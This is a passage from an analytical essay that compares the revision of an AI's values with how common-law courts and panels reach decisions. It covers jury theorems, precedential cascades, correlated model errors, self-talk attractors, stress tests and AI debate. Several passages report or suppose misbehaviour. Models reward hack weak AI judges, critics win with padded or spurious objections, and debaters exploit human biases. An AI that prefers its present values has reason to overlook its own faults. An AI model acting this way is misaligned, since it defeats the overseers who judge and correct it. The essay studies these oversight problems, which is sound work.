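Lone rule-followers are also bad at noticing their own failures. Ainslie and Monterosso point out that a lapse lowers a person's confidence in her whole rule, so not noticing it serves even her long-term interest. If she does notice, she tends to protect the rule by making an exception for the situation in which it failed. She might decide, for example, that she can control her temper except with incompetent clerks. A lawyer would call this distinguishing. Within the exception she has only a record of failure, so she stops trying. In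 court, an opponent would challenge such a convenient distinction, but an AI that draws its own distinctions and writes its own case notes has no opponent.

An AI without human impatience may not need bright lines to control itself, but it would still need them to resist manipulators and to be predictable. Outsiders can check whether it followed a rule about named victims much more easily than whether it took reasonable care. Institutions have similar reasons to prefer bright lines, as California's legislature did when it replaced the court's flexible duty. But the law can soften a rule that has become too rigid, and Ainslie and Monterosso mention the courts of equity that the English set up long ago for that purpose. In their account, individuals often binge instead. An alcoholic whose sober life is too confined by rules may do better, by his own standards, with an occasional escape than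 with perfect control. Developers who give an AI strict precedents and no proper way to revise them should expect it to stay rigid or to escape the precedents in ways they did not plan.

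## What do many judges add that one reasoner lacks?

In the California cases, a higher court revived the Tarasoffs' suit, Mosk recorded an objection, and Tobriner's colleagues outvoted him in 1980. Courts in other states tried other rules. Judges also retire, and their successors may see an old decision differently.

Developers can run as many copies of an AI as they like, or put the same question to several different models. Whether this makes up for the lack of other judges depends on which function of having many judges is needed: averaging out errors, reviewing a decision with fresh eyes, recording dissent, trying different rules side by side, or replacing the people who decide.

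### Nine judges against one

Only trial judges normally decide alone. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) point out that panels nearly always get larger as a court's authority grows, and they attribute this to a "naive belief" that more judges reach better decisions.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave that belief a mathematical basis in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of them right. If each member votes sincerely on the same question, is more likely than not to pick the right answer, and errs independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

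Take nine judges who are each right 65 per cent of the time. A majority needs at least five of them, and the chance that exactly k are right is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine, times 0.65 to the power k, times 0.35 to the power 9 − k. Adding up the cases from five to nine gives

0.219 + 0.272 + 0.216 + 0.100 + 0.021 = 0.828

so the majority is right about 83 per cent of the time. Three such judges would manage 72 per cent, and twenty-five would manage 94. The effect also runs in reverse. If each of the nine were right only 45 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than any one of them.

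If all nine judges share one judgment in 80 per cent of cases, perhaps because they learned the same doctrine from the same teachers, the panel is only as accurate as one judge in those cases. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.83, or 69 per cent, so the eight extra judges add four percentage points. Adding a thousand judges who shared their judgment just as often could not raise it above 72 per cent.

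A close vote is weak evidence even when the judges are independent. Suppose each judge is right 65 per cent of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other, so a five-to-four decision is only as reliable as a single judge, at 65 per cent, while a seven-to-two decision is right about 96 per cent of the time. In *Five to Four*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron likewise finds that arguments from accuracy work badly for the bare majorities common on the US Supreme Court.

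The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Vermeule (2007), in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, notes that legal questions often have one, at least in part, because they depend on a fact or on which rule would best serve an agreed goal. Examples are whether psychiatrists can predict violence and whether a duty to warn drives patients away. But there may be no right answer to how much confidentiality is worth when a life is at risk. If there isn't, a vote among judges or copies of an AI shows what they favour, and the theorem gives no reason to think the majority is right.

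### How courts copy one another's mistakes

A court that follows precedent gives up some of its own judgment, so courts that do this are not independent voters. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, modelled appeals courts that each have private information about how the Supreme Court would read a law and can see other appeals courts' earlier rulings. In the model, later courts rely more and more on those rulings and less on their own information.

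A simple model shows how badly this can go. Courts face the same question one after another, and each court's own reading is right 65 per cent of the time. They see earlier rulings but not the doubts behind them, and a court that is torn follows its own reading. If the first two courts agree, the third has two rulings to set against one reading of its own, so it does best to follow them whatever its own reading. The fourth court therefore learns nothing from the third's ruling and does the same, as does every later court. The first two courts are both wrong in about 12 per cent of cases and both right in 42 per cent. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts afresh. About 22 per cent of these sequences eventually settle on the wrong answer, however many courts join. If thirteen courts decided separately, the majority would be wrong only 13 per cent of the time.

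Economists call such a sequence an informational cascade, and legal scholars have debated how often cascades occur in courts. Vermeule reports that Eric Talley, in *Precedential Cascades*, argued on theoretical grounds that they are unlikely. Daughety and Reinganum give a real example, in which the Supreme Court struck down a basic provision of a law that six federal appeals courts had upheld. One case can't show how common cascades are, but it suggests that they are hard to notice, because the Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree, so a shared mistake may never reach it.

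The Supreme Court sometimes counts agreement among the appeals courts as evidence. In *United States v. Tinklenberg*, Bruhl notes, the majority gave "strong consideration" to the fact that all but one of the appeals courts had read a statute the same way. That is reasonable if each court worked out the question for itself, but if most of them followed the first two, the Supreme Court is counting the same opinion several times.

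Vermeule finds a paradox in valuing precedent as the stored wisdom of many judges. A judge who defers to precedent for that reason adds no wisdom of her own, so the more sensibly each judge defers, the less wisdom the precedent contains. His argument is about constitutional law, where he thinks judges should compare precedent with the collective judgment of legislatures and framers. He takes no position on whether precedent works well in ordinary common law, but the paradox doesn't depend on the subject of the case.

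He adds that the theorem requires only statistical independence, so judges can still argue with and persuade one another, as long as none of them votes a certain way simply because another did. Shared background is a greater problem. Judges are all lawyers, and if lawyers as a group overrate legal procedure, their errors on that subject will be in the same direction and a vote won't cancel them.

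In an example by the political scientist Krishna Ladha that Vermeule cites, three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time. Two newcomers join who are each right only 30 per cent of the time, but who tend to be right when the experts are wrong. One set of cases that fits these numbers is this:

| Cases out of 100 | Experts who are right | Newcomers who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
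| 20 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 20 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The experts alone have a correct majority in 80 cases, and all five judges together have one in every case. Nobody could recruit newcomers whose errors fit so neatly, but the example shows why a weaker judge who thinks differently can help a panel more than another strong judge who thinks the same way.

An AI with a file of precedents faces the paradox too, but its developers can address it by withholding the file from some copies, letting them decide the case afresh, and comparing their answers with the recorded ones. Courts lack this remedy because judges cannot forget precedents they have read. If the fresh copies keep disagreeing with a precedent, something is wrong with either the precedent or the copies.

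### Appeal, dissent, parallel courts and turnover

Having many judges also helps in ways that do not depend on adding up votes. In an appeal, judges who had no part in a decision look at it again, and their view replaces the earlier one. Hardiman (2026) writes in *The Judiciary Act of 1925* that federal litigants in the United States usually get two hearings, one in a trial court and one in an appeals court. The Supreme Court has chosen its own cases since that Act and decides fewer than seventy a year, so it rarely overturns an appeals court.

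A written dissent preserves the losing argument after the vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), a vigorous dissent may alert Congress to a legal question on which judges strongly disagree. But justices once tended to keep their disagreement to themselves, and Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, links their early habits of dissent to the Court's institutional prestige. Having several judges is therefore not enough to produce written disagreement, because the institution must also let them publish it.

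Parallel courts can try different rules at the same time. Where the Supreme Court has not settled a question of federal law, each of the thirteen federal appeals courts may decide it independently. The Congressional Research Service counted 97 decisions in 2025 that created or deepened a conflict between these courts, 28 of them on criminal law. The Supreme Court uses such conflicts to help choose its cases, and they often make up around 70 per cent of its docket. But the first published ruling by three judges generally binds every later panel of the same appeals court, so an early mistake can last there for years. While a conflict lasts, people in the same situation are treated differently depending on where they live.

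Turnover brings in judges who know more and were not party to the old decision. Vermeule, following Jeremy Bentham, notes that later judges can see how earlier rulings turned out. Turnover also brings in judges with different convictions, which could make the law swing wildly. Barrett's *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement* (2013), written before she joined the Supreme Court, argues that stare decisis tempers these swings by requiring a new majority to justify overturning an old decision rather than rely on its votes alone. She also lists life tenure on a multimember court as a source of continuity. Justices leave one or two at a time, so most of those serving in any year also sat the year before.

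### Asking the same mind again

The simplest substitute for a second judge is to ask the first one twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked hundreds of volunteers questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third. The delay probably helped because people had forgotten their first answer and drew on somewhat different knowledge for the second.

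Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found a way to get some of that benefit without the wait. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), people estimated the dates of historical events. Some of them then had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a second estimate based on those reasons. Averaging their two estimates improved accuracy more than averaging the estimates of people who simply guessed twice.

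A language model produces its answers partly at random. When a developer samples the same question many times, each copy starts without any memory of the other answers, like Vul and Pashler's volunteers after three weeks. The volunteers may have come across something relevant in that time, but the copies have the same weights and have learned nothing new. Repeated sampling should therefore remove slips, such as a misread name or a dropped step in an argument, but leave a settled misconception in place.

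Instructions like Herzog and Hertwig's can change which part of its knowledge a model uses. A developer could tell one copy of the emotional-support system to think like a therapist and another to think like the threatened woman's brother. It is uncertain how much difference this makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that the computer programs a model writes vary less than the programs it learned from. Changing the temperature or the prompts did not fix this, and the problem was worse in models tuned on human feedback. The study measured variety in code, so role instructions might still help a model notice a moral consideration it had overlooked, but its findings make it unsafe to treat ten copies with different instructions as ten judges.

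### Asking a different model

Models from different companies look more like a real panel. Kim and colleagues tested how different they are, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and checked how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if they guessed among wrong answers |
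|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Good models will also agree on the "wrong" answer where the answer key is mistaken. Still, some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

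Different origins helped less than one might hope. In the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and a shared basic design added about 8 more. Most of the agreement remained even when models shared neither. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. A developer who fills a panel with the strongest models available therefore picks the members most likely to fail together and leaves out Ladha's newcomers.

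*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If fifteen models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, although some of those successes may have been luck. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding their answers in sources. But identifying the best model requires an answer key, and nobody has one for questions about values.

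*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a finer measure. It samples five answers to a hard science question from each of two models and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, for 25 pairs. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it measures how often both are wrong in the same way. The paper concludes that an estimate of how differently two models produce their answers predicts this rate. If that holds up, developers could choose panel members by how differently they fail, which would be a better guide than which company made them.

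All these tests use questions with known answers, but the judgments that matter for an AI's values are less clear-cut. In the closest task in this research, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two models' gaps always rose and fell together. Part of this comes from the method, since an odd human rating shifts both models' gaps in the same direction. But models also seem to share leanings on judgment calls, and people may differ from one another more than models do. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different models' responses on creative tasks were much more alike than different people's.

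### When copies talk to each other

Judges on a panel discuss a case before they decide it, so developers might let copies of a model do the same. Anthropic described one such conversation in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of one model and let them talk, with no task beyond an open invitation to act freely. The copies thanked each other, praised the unity of all things and finally exchanged messages about silence. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described a feedback loop that seemed to end in something like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. People came to call this the "spiritual bliss attractor". An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points and tends to stay in.

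How often it happens depends on how one counts. A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, puts it at about 100 per cent of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4. A later summary of Anthropic's experiments, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models and reports only the most common topic for each:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
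|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |

So the mysticism was a feature of particular models. Later models tended to settle on other subjects, but the tendency to settle has faded more slowly. In an informal experiment with Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* found that paired copies reliably fell into a few hard-to-break patterns, including one in which they could not stop saying goodbye.

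This probably happens because each copy responds to the other's message, both lean the same way, and neither pushes back, so a slight leaning grows with every turn. A conversation with no set topic is a poor model of a court, and a concrete dispute would give the copies something specific to discuss. Anthropic also found that when Claude Opus 4 could end a conversation with itself, it did so after seven turns on average, so the longest loops are partly due to the set-up. But a panel of copies discussing whether their values should change would be having a fairly open-ended conversation, and its members would share the same leanings about those values.

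Courts and police already know that collecting answers independently is a partial remedy. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy cites federal guidelines that tell investigators to separate witnesses so that they cannot influence one another, and observes that jurors who vote simultaneously avoid the cascade that starts when they vote in turn. Copies can likewise write down their answers before they see anyone else's. That stops them from amplifying a shared error, though each will still make it. Vermeule (2009), in *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory*, warns of bottlenecks, where an institution gathers many views and then passes them all through one decision-maker. If a hundred copies vote and one copy reads the answers and writes the precedent, later copies will follow that one copy's understanding of the vote.

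### Which of these jobs can copies do?

Copies are best suited to trying rules in parallel. A developer could have some copies of the support system alert a person only when a user names a victim, and others whenever the details are enough to identify her, and compare the results. Because the copies differ only in the rule, any difference in results would come from the rule, whereas Texas and Virginia differ in many other ways. Someone would still have to find out what happened to the women, and the experiment would expose some of them to the worse rule. The range of rules would also be narrower if the same model proposed all of them. The Texas court, for example, relied on a Texas statute that a Californian judge, or a copy of one, would have had no reason to consider.

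Appeal to another copy of the system helps against errors that come from the conversation. Suppose a man spends three hours persuading the system that he is a police officer who needs his wife's confidences. A fresh copy that reads only the request and the facts has not been exposed to that persuasion and may well refuse. Appeal to a copy helps much less against errors in the weights. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A copy that reviews another copy's decision would approve every error that both reliably make. Appeals against those errors have to go to a reviewer with different leanings, which may be a person, or a weaker model if it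 fails on different cases.

Dissent among copies of a model is easy to record but hard to produce. If thirty copies out of a hundred think that a vague threat does not justify a call to the police, the file can keep their best argument beside the decision, which is more than the early Supreme Court usually published. The Colombian results suggest that minority answers are worth keeping. But when a bias is in the weights, all hundred copies will agree, and their agreement will amount to only one opinion. Human judges can also keep dissenting for years, as Brennan and Marshall did on the death penalty because they cared enough to continue. A developer can instruct a copy to argue the other side, as in the debates between models that some researchers propose, but no copy will raise the objection again next year unless people arrange for it.

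An AI differs most from a court in turnover. When a developer replaces a model, every copy can change on the same day, as if all nine justices retired at once, leaving nobody who remembered the old cases. Developers could imitate a court by keeping several generations of models on a panel and replacing one seat with each release. New members would bring later knowledge and would have to justify any change to the older ones. Whether they would bring independent judgment depends on how the developer trained them. Retiring U.S. justices do not appoint their successors, because the president nominates new justices and the Senate confirms them. An AI that selects the training examples for the next model, or grades its answers, comes close to appointing its successor, which may share its mistakes from the start.

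## Who brings the hard cases if there are no opposing parties?

A panel of models can only answer the questions that reach it, however carefully a developer picks the panel. Courts get their questions from other people. The California Supreme Court ruled on a therapist's duty to warn because Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and it could not have taken up the subject on its own. In 1793, while Britain and France were at war, President Washington's administration sent the US Supreme Court a list of questions about the country's treaty obligations, and the justices declined to answer. Some courts, including Canada's Supreme Court, do advise governments this way, but US federal courts still wait for a real dispute. Even the US Supreme Court, which now chooses most of its cases, chooses them from petitions that losing parties file.

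A self-refining AI can raise any question about its values at any time, or avoid it forever, without involving anyone who has something to lose.

### What opposing parties do for a judge

Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* describes an adversary system, in its simplest form, as one that puts conflicting views of fact and law to an impartial and "relatively passive" arbiter. Because the arbiter is passive, each party has to look for the facts and arguments that the other would leave out. In *Tarasoff*, the psychiatrists' own associations argued that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. Professions seldom volunteer evidence of what they can't do, but these associations did because their members would be liable if the court thought they could predict violence reliably.

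In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) defined adjudication by how the affected people take part, which is by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must attend to them. A judge at a livestock fair may be as impartial as a court judge, but she doesn't have to hear arguments from the farmers. A court judge who sleeps through the lawyers' arguments has failed at her job, whereas a voter may fall asleep during a candidate's broadcast without doing anything very wrong.

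Fuller's best-known argument for opposing advocates is psychological. In a 1958 report for the American Bar Association, written with John Randall, he observed that someone who hears evidence without advocates soon sees a familiar pattern in it and labels the case accordingly. She does this in good faith, because she needs a working theory to make sense of the evidence. But she then notices the facts that fit her theory and overlooks those that don't. Two advocates delay the label, because each keeps giving her reasons to doubt the pattern the other presents. Fuller didn't think one person could both judge a case and argue each side, since she would have to put each side's case with full conviction and then forget that she had done so.

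In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and his colleagues led some volunteers to expect a certain verdict before they heard the evidence. This expectation affected the volunteers' judgments less when two opposed presenters gave the evidence than when one neutral presenter did. In another experiment, law students acted as investigators. Those who worked for one side and found the early facts unfavourable to their client kept looking longer, so the decision-maker heard a more evenly balanced set of facts than really existed and could mistake a one-sided question for a close one.

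Lawsuits between opposing parties leave out other people whom the ruling affects. Fuller imagined a court finding a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing. If nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others, the railway must now build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents may kill more people than the crossings did. The workers who would die are not in court. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. He thought nearly every case was partly polycentric, and that courts could cope by reading precedents loosely and correcting the law as later cases revealed its side effects. An AI's ruling on one conversation may govern millions of others the same day, so it has more side effects to discover. Fuller's remedy works only if the people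 who suffer them can bring the later cases.

### Do bad rules attract more lawsuits?

Some economists have argued that litigants improve the law even if judges don't try to. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traces the idea to two 1977 papers by Paul Rubin and George Priest. They reason that people who lose under an inefficient rule, one that leaves people worse off overall than another rule would, have more reason to contest it. Courts therefore reconsider inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, so the efficient ones last longer.

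A small model shows how much this could achieve. Suppose there are only two possible rules, and whenever somebody challenges the one in force, the judge picks between them by tossing a coin. People challenge the worse rule in 40 per cent of the years when it is in force, and the better rule in 10 per cent. The worse rule then gives way in 20 per cent of its years and the better one in 5 per cent, so over the long run the better rule is in force for

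20 / (20 + 5) = 80 per cent of the time.

The judges contribute nothing to this result. But suppose the people harmed by the worse rule are poor, or don't know what happened to them, and challenge it in only 5 per cent of the years it is in force. It is then overturned in 2.5 per cent of those years, and the better rule is in force 2.5 / (2.5 + 5) of the time, or a third, so the same mechanism now favours the worse rule.

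The legal scholar Marc Galanter had already explained why challenges might be so lopsided, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). An insurer or a large landlord is a repeat player that expects to be in court on the same question many times, while an injured driver or an evicted tenant is usually there once. The insurer can settle with a driver whose case might set a damaging precedent and go to trial against one with a weak case. The driver has no reason to refuse the money for the chance to set a precedent. Rubin's model has the same weakness, since the law moves towards efficient rules in it only when both sides have a lasting interest in the rule.

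Gillian Hadfield took the objection further in *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992), arguing that even judges who want the best rule learn from a skewed sample, because the rule in force helps determine which disputes arise. Her argument applies to Justice Clark's worry in *Tarasoff* that patients would avoid therapy if therapists had to warn potential victims. Someone who avoids therapy makes no threats to a therapist, so his case can't reach a court, even if many people do the same.

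In a 1984 paper with Benjamin Klein, Priest returned to the question of which disputes reach trial. Suppose a claim is worth 100 and a trial would cost each side 10. If both sides put the plaintiff's chances at 70 per cent, she expects 60 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 80, so any settlement between those figures suits them both. If the defendant instead puts her chances at 40 per cent, he expects to lose only 50, which is less than she expects to gain, and they go to court. Trials therefore concentrate on disputes in which the two sides disagree about how the law will apply, and Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of them. Niblett and colleagues note that the prediction fails in many areas of law, for instance where one side has more at stake or knows more. Settlement still keeps many easy cases out of court, but an AI that picks its own questions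 has no comparable filter.

Niblett and colleagues then used the economic loss rule to test whether a legal rule settles on an efficient form. One of them, Richard Posner, was a federal appeals judge who had argued since 1973 that judges have reasons to make the common law efficient. Under the rule, if a builder fits windows badly and the rain comes in, the owner can sue him for negligence over ruined furniture but not over the cost of refitting the windows, though she may have a claim for that under her contract. Niblett and colleagues read all 461 decisions they could find in which American state appeals courts had considered the rule in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. The construction industry changed little in that time and differed little between states, so there was little reason for the best rule to vary.

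For about twenty years, courts made fewer and fewer exceptions. From the mid-1990s they made more, including exceptions that most other states rejected. Colorado's courts let homeowners sue builders, but neighbouring Utah's did not. Niblett and colleagues write that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. Courts made unusual exceptions in 18 per cent of cases where a weak plaintiff faced a strong defendant and in 7 per cent where both were strong, which suggests that sympathy played some part.

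The study covers one rule, on a disputed border between contract and accident law, and it can't rule out that each odd decision was right on facts the opinion left out. States with more cases did make fewer unusual exceptions, so experience helped a little. *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law* (Levmore, 2019) describes a broader pattern that fits these findings, in which legal systems agree on many aims, such as discouraging theft and negligence, but differ in the details. It is therefore doubtful that litigation would reliably produce good rules for an AI, even with lawyers on both sides. Fuller and Galanter give a better reason to want opposing parties, which is that somebody has to care enough to bring the case.

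### Kant's inner court

People bring cases against themselves. In his lectures on ethics, Kant compared conscience with a court. He said each person has an inner accuser, judge, and advocate, and he identified the advocate with self-love. The advocate makes excuses, the accuser tries to rebut them, and the judge acquits or condemns.

Kant makes the same comparison in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), but warns that it is absurd to picture the accused and the judge as the same person, because the accuser would then lose every time. He was worried that people who judge themselves would acquit themselves out of self-love, since the judge shares the defendant's interest in the verdict.

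Kant's remedy is that a person's conscience must think of someone else as the judge, either an actual person or an ideal one created by reason. The ideal judge would have to see into people's hearts and have authority over all their duties. Kant thought this amounted to the idea of God, though he denied that having the idea proves that God exists. In a footnote he explained how one human being can occupy two places in the court. A person as a source of the moral law is distinct from the same person as a creature with needs and inclinations.

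Imagining a stricter judge may well make someone more honest with himself. But it doesn't give him any new facts, because he can't imagine the judge pointing out something he has never noticed. Kahn (2015), in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, argues that for Kant, a person uses reason to decide whether an act is permissible, and conscience only to check whether he has done his duty and examined the act with due diligence. Kahn can't establish how much diligence Kant thought was due.

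An AI with an inner court of this kind could truthfully record that it had considered objections to its decision, even if those objections were weak. Kant held that, as far as guilt goes, nobody can require more of a person than to act according to his conscience. California's court required more of therapists. It asked what a competent therapist would have found out, and other therapists could testify about that.

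### Cases from the AI itself and from its users

An AI that revises its own values could invent hard cases for itself, as judges do. Tobriner, for example, imagined a patient who plans to assassinate the President. An AI could invent thousands of cases in an afternoon, but whoever holds a rule tends to think of cases that fit it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many assumed that the numbers had to go up by two, proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, and grew more confident with each success. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six volunteers got it right at their first attempt, because the others hadn't tried enough sets that they expected to fail.

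Telling an AI to look for cases where its rule gives bad answers should help, but the AI still decides which answers are bad. If the emotional-support system has learned to give too little weight to the women its users talk about, it will invent few cases in which that matters, and it will see nothing wrong with its answers to those. It also has no incentive to find the fault, and if it prefers its present values, it has a reason to overlook it.

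Real users bring real cases, with details nobody would think to invent, and they care about the result. But they report some kinds of mistake more than others. Suppose the support system sometimes alerts someone when it should have kept a confidence, and sometimes keeps a confidence when it should have alerted someone. A man whose confidence it broke can complain to the developer, but a woman it failed to warn usually won't know to complain. If the developer revises the rule whenever complaints pile up, the system will keep more and more confidences, and each revision will look like a success because complaints will fall. This is the same as the small model of litigation, except that the challenge rates are reversed.

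Users can also be repeat players. The man who keeps returning with new stories to learn what his wife said in confidence wants a favourable precedent, as Galanter's insurer does. The developer is the largest repeat player, since it handles every complaint and decides which ones the system will treat as cases. It can refund an unhappy customer without changing the rule.

### Hired testers and stress tests

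Developers also hire people to attack their systems before release. A tester who earns a bonus for every failure she finds has a reason to search hard, much as a lawyer does, and she doesn't share the AI's habits of thought. But she works for the developer, which decides what counts as a failure and whether to publish it, so she will look for the failures it pays for. A lawyer's client has a grievance before anyone offers to pay for it.

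Stress tests try to find hard cases systematically. Companies publish written principles for their models, and these can conflict, just as a therapist's duty of confidentiality can conflict with the duty of protection. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 generated scenarios that each force a model to put one value ahead of another. The researchers gave them to twelve leading models and looked for disagreement. Where the models disagreed strongly, their answers broke the written principles 5 to 13 times as often. The tests exposed principles that contradicted each other, principles too coarse to tell a good answer from a poor one, and wording that models interpreted differently.

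Looking for disagreement sets aside the questions about written principles on which everyone expects the same answer, roughly as settlement does for courts. It is cheaper than litigation, and nobody has to get hurt first. But models from different companies share many errors, so a question that all twelve get wrong in the same way looks easy. And each scenario sets one listed value against another, so an interest that nobody listed will turn up only by luck. The railway's construction workers would have been hard to find this way. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* also found systematic differences in which values each company's models put first, so some of the disagreements probably reflect the companies' training more than the difficulty of the question. Someone still has to decide which answer was right, and the twelve models lose nothing if that person decides badly.

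### Debate between models

Debate is the closest imitation of a courtroom. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, who may know much less than they do. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a system rewarded for winning would learn to tell the truth.

Debate's early successes came from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about a hidden story correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, against 60 per cent without any help. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in three such studies from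 2023 and 2024, judges did worse with a consultant than with debaters when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Many human errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Critics say this comparison handicaps the consultant, since an adviser that chose its own answer might be right far more often.

Recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge disputed claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific developments such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief.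 They put the same questions to AI judges. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the judges heard the arguments.

| Study | Judge | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | not tested | 85% → 90% |

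In both studies, the results with human judges favour debate. A lone adviser was especially harmful to people who were right at the start. When Rahman and colleagues gave such people an adviser who argued for the wrong answer, only about half kept the right one. But 58 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a question with two answers. The results with AI judges are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after a debate, although the drop could be chance, and most of the other models that Carro and colleagues tested without planting a belief in them changed little or got worse. This matters for a self-refining AI because people can't attend all its debates, so most would be held before an AI judge.

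In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic tasks, and let a critic agree or disagree with each proposed solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in two. It helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Letting the two sides rebut each other brought no measurable improvement over a single independent critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general law, but their explanation fits what a court expects of a judge, who has to test arguments as well as listen to them.

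Debate may help more in training than in a single decision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to reward hack, which means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Its scores rose while its share of correct answers fell. The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic that earned whatever score the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct answers peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when an answer key replaced the judge.

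The researchers had to limit the critic to achieve this. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so they capped critiques at 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the normal result of such training unless someone restricts the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

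Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue over who had committed the crime in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. Some rewrites added length or jargon, and others included a fallacy or anchored the judge on an early claim. Among 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a debater trained to win over thousands of rounds will find the versions that work.

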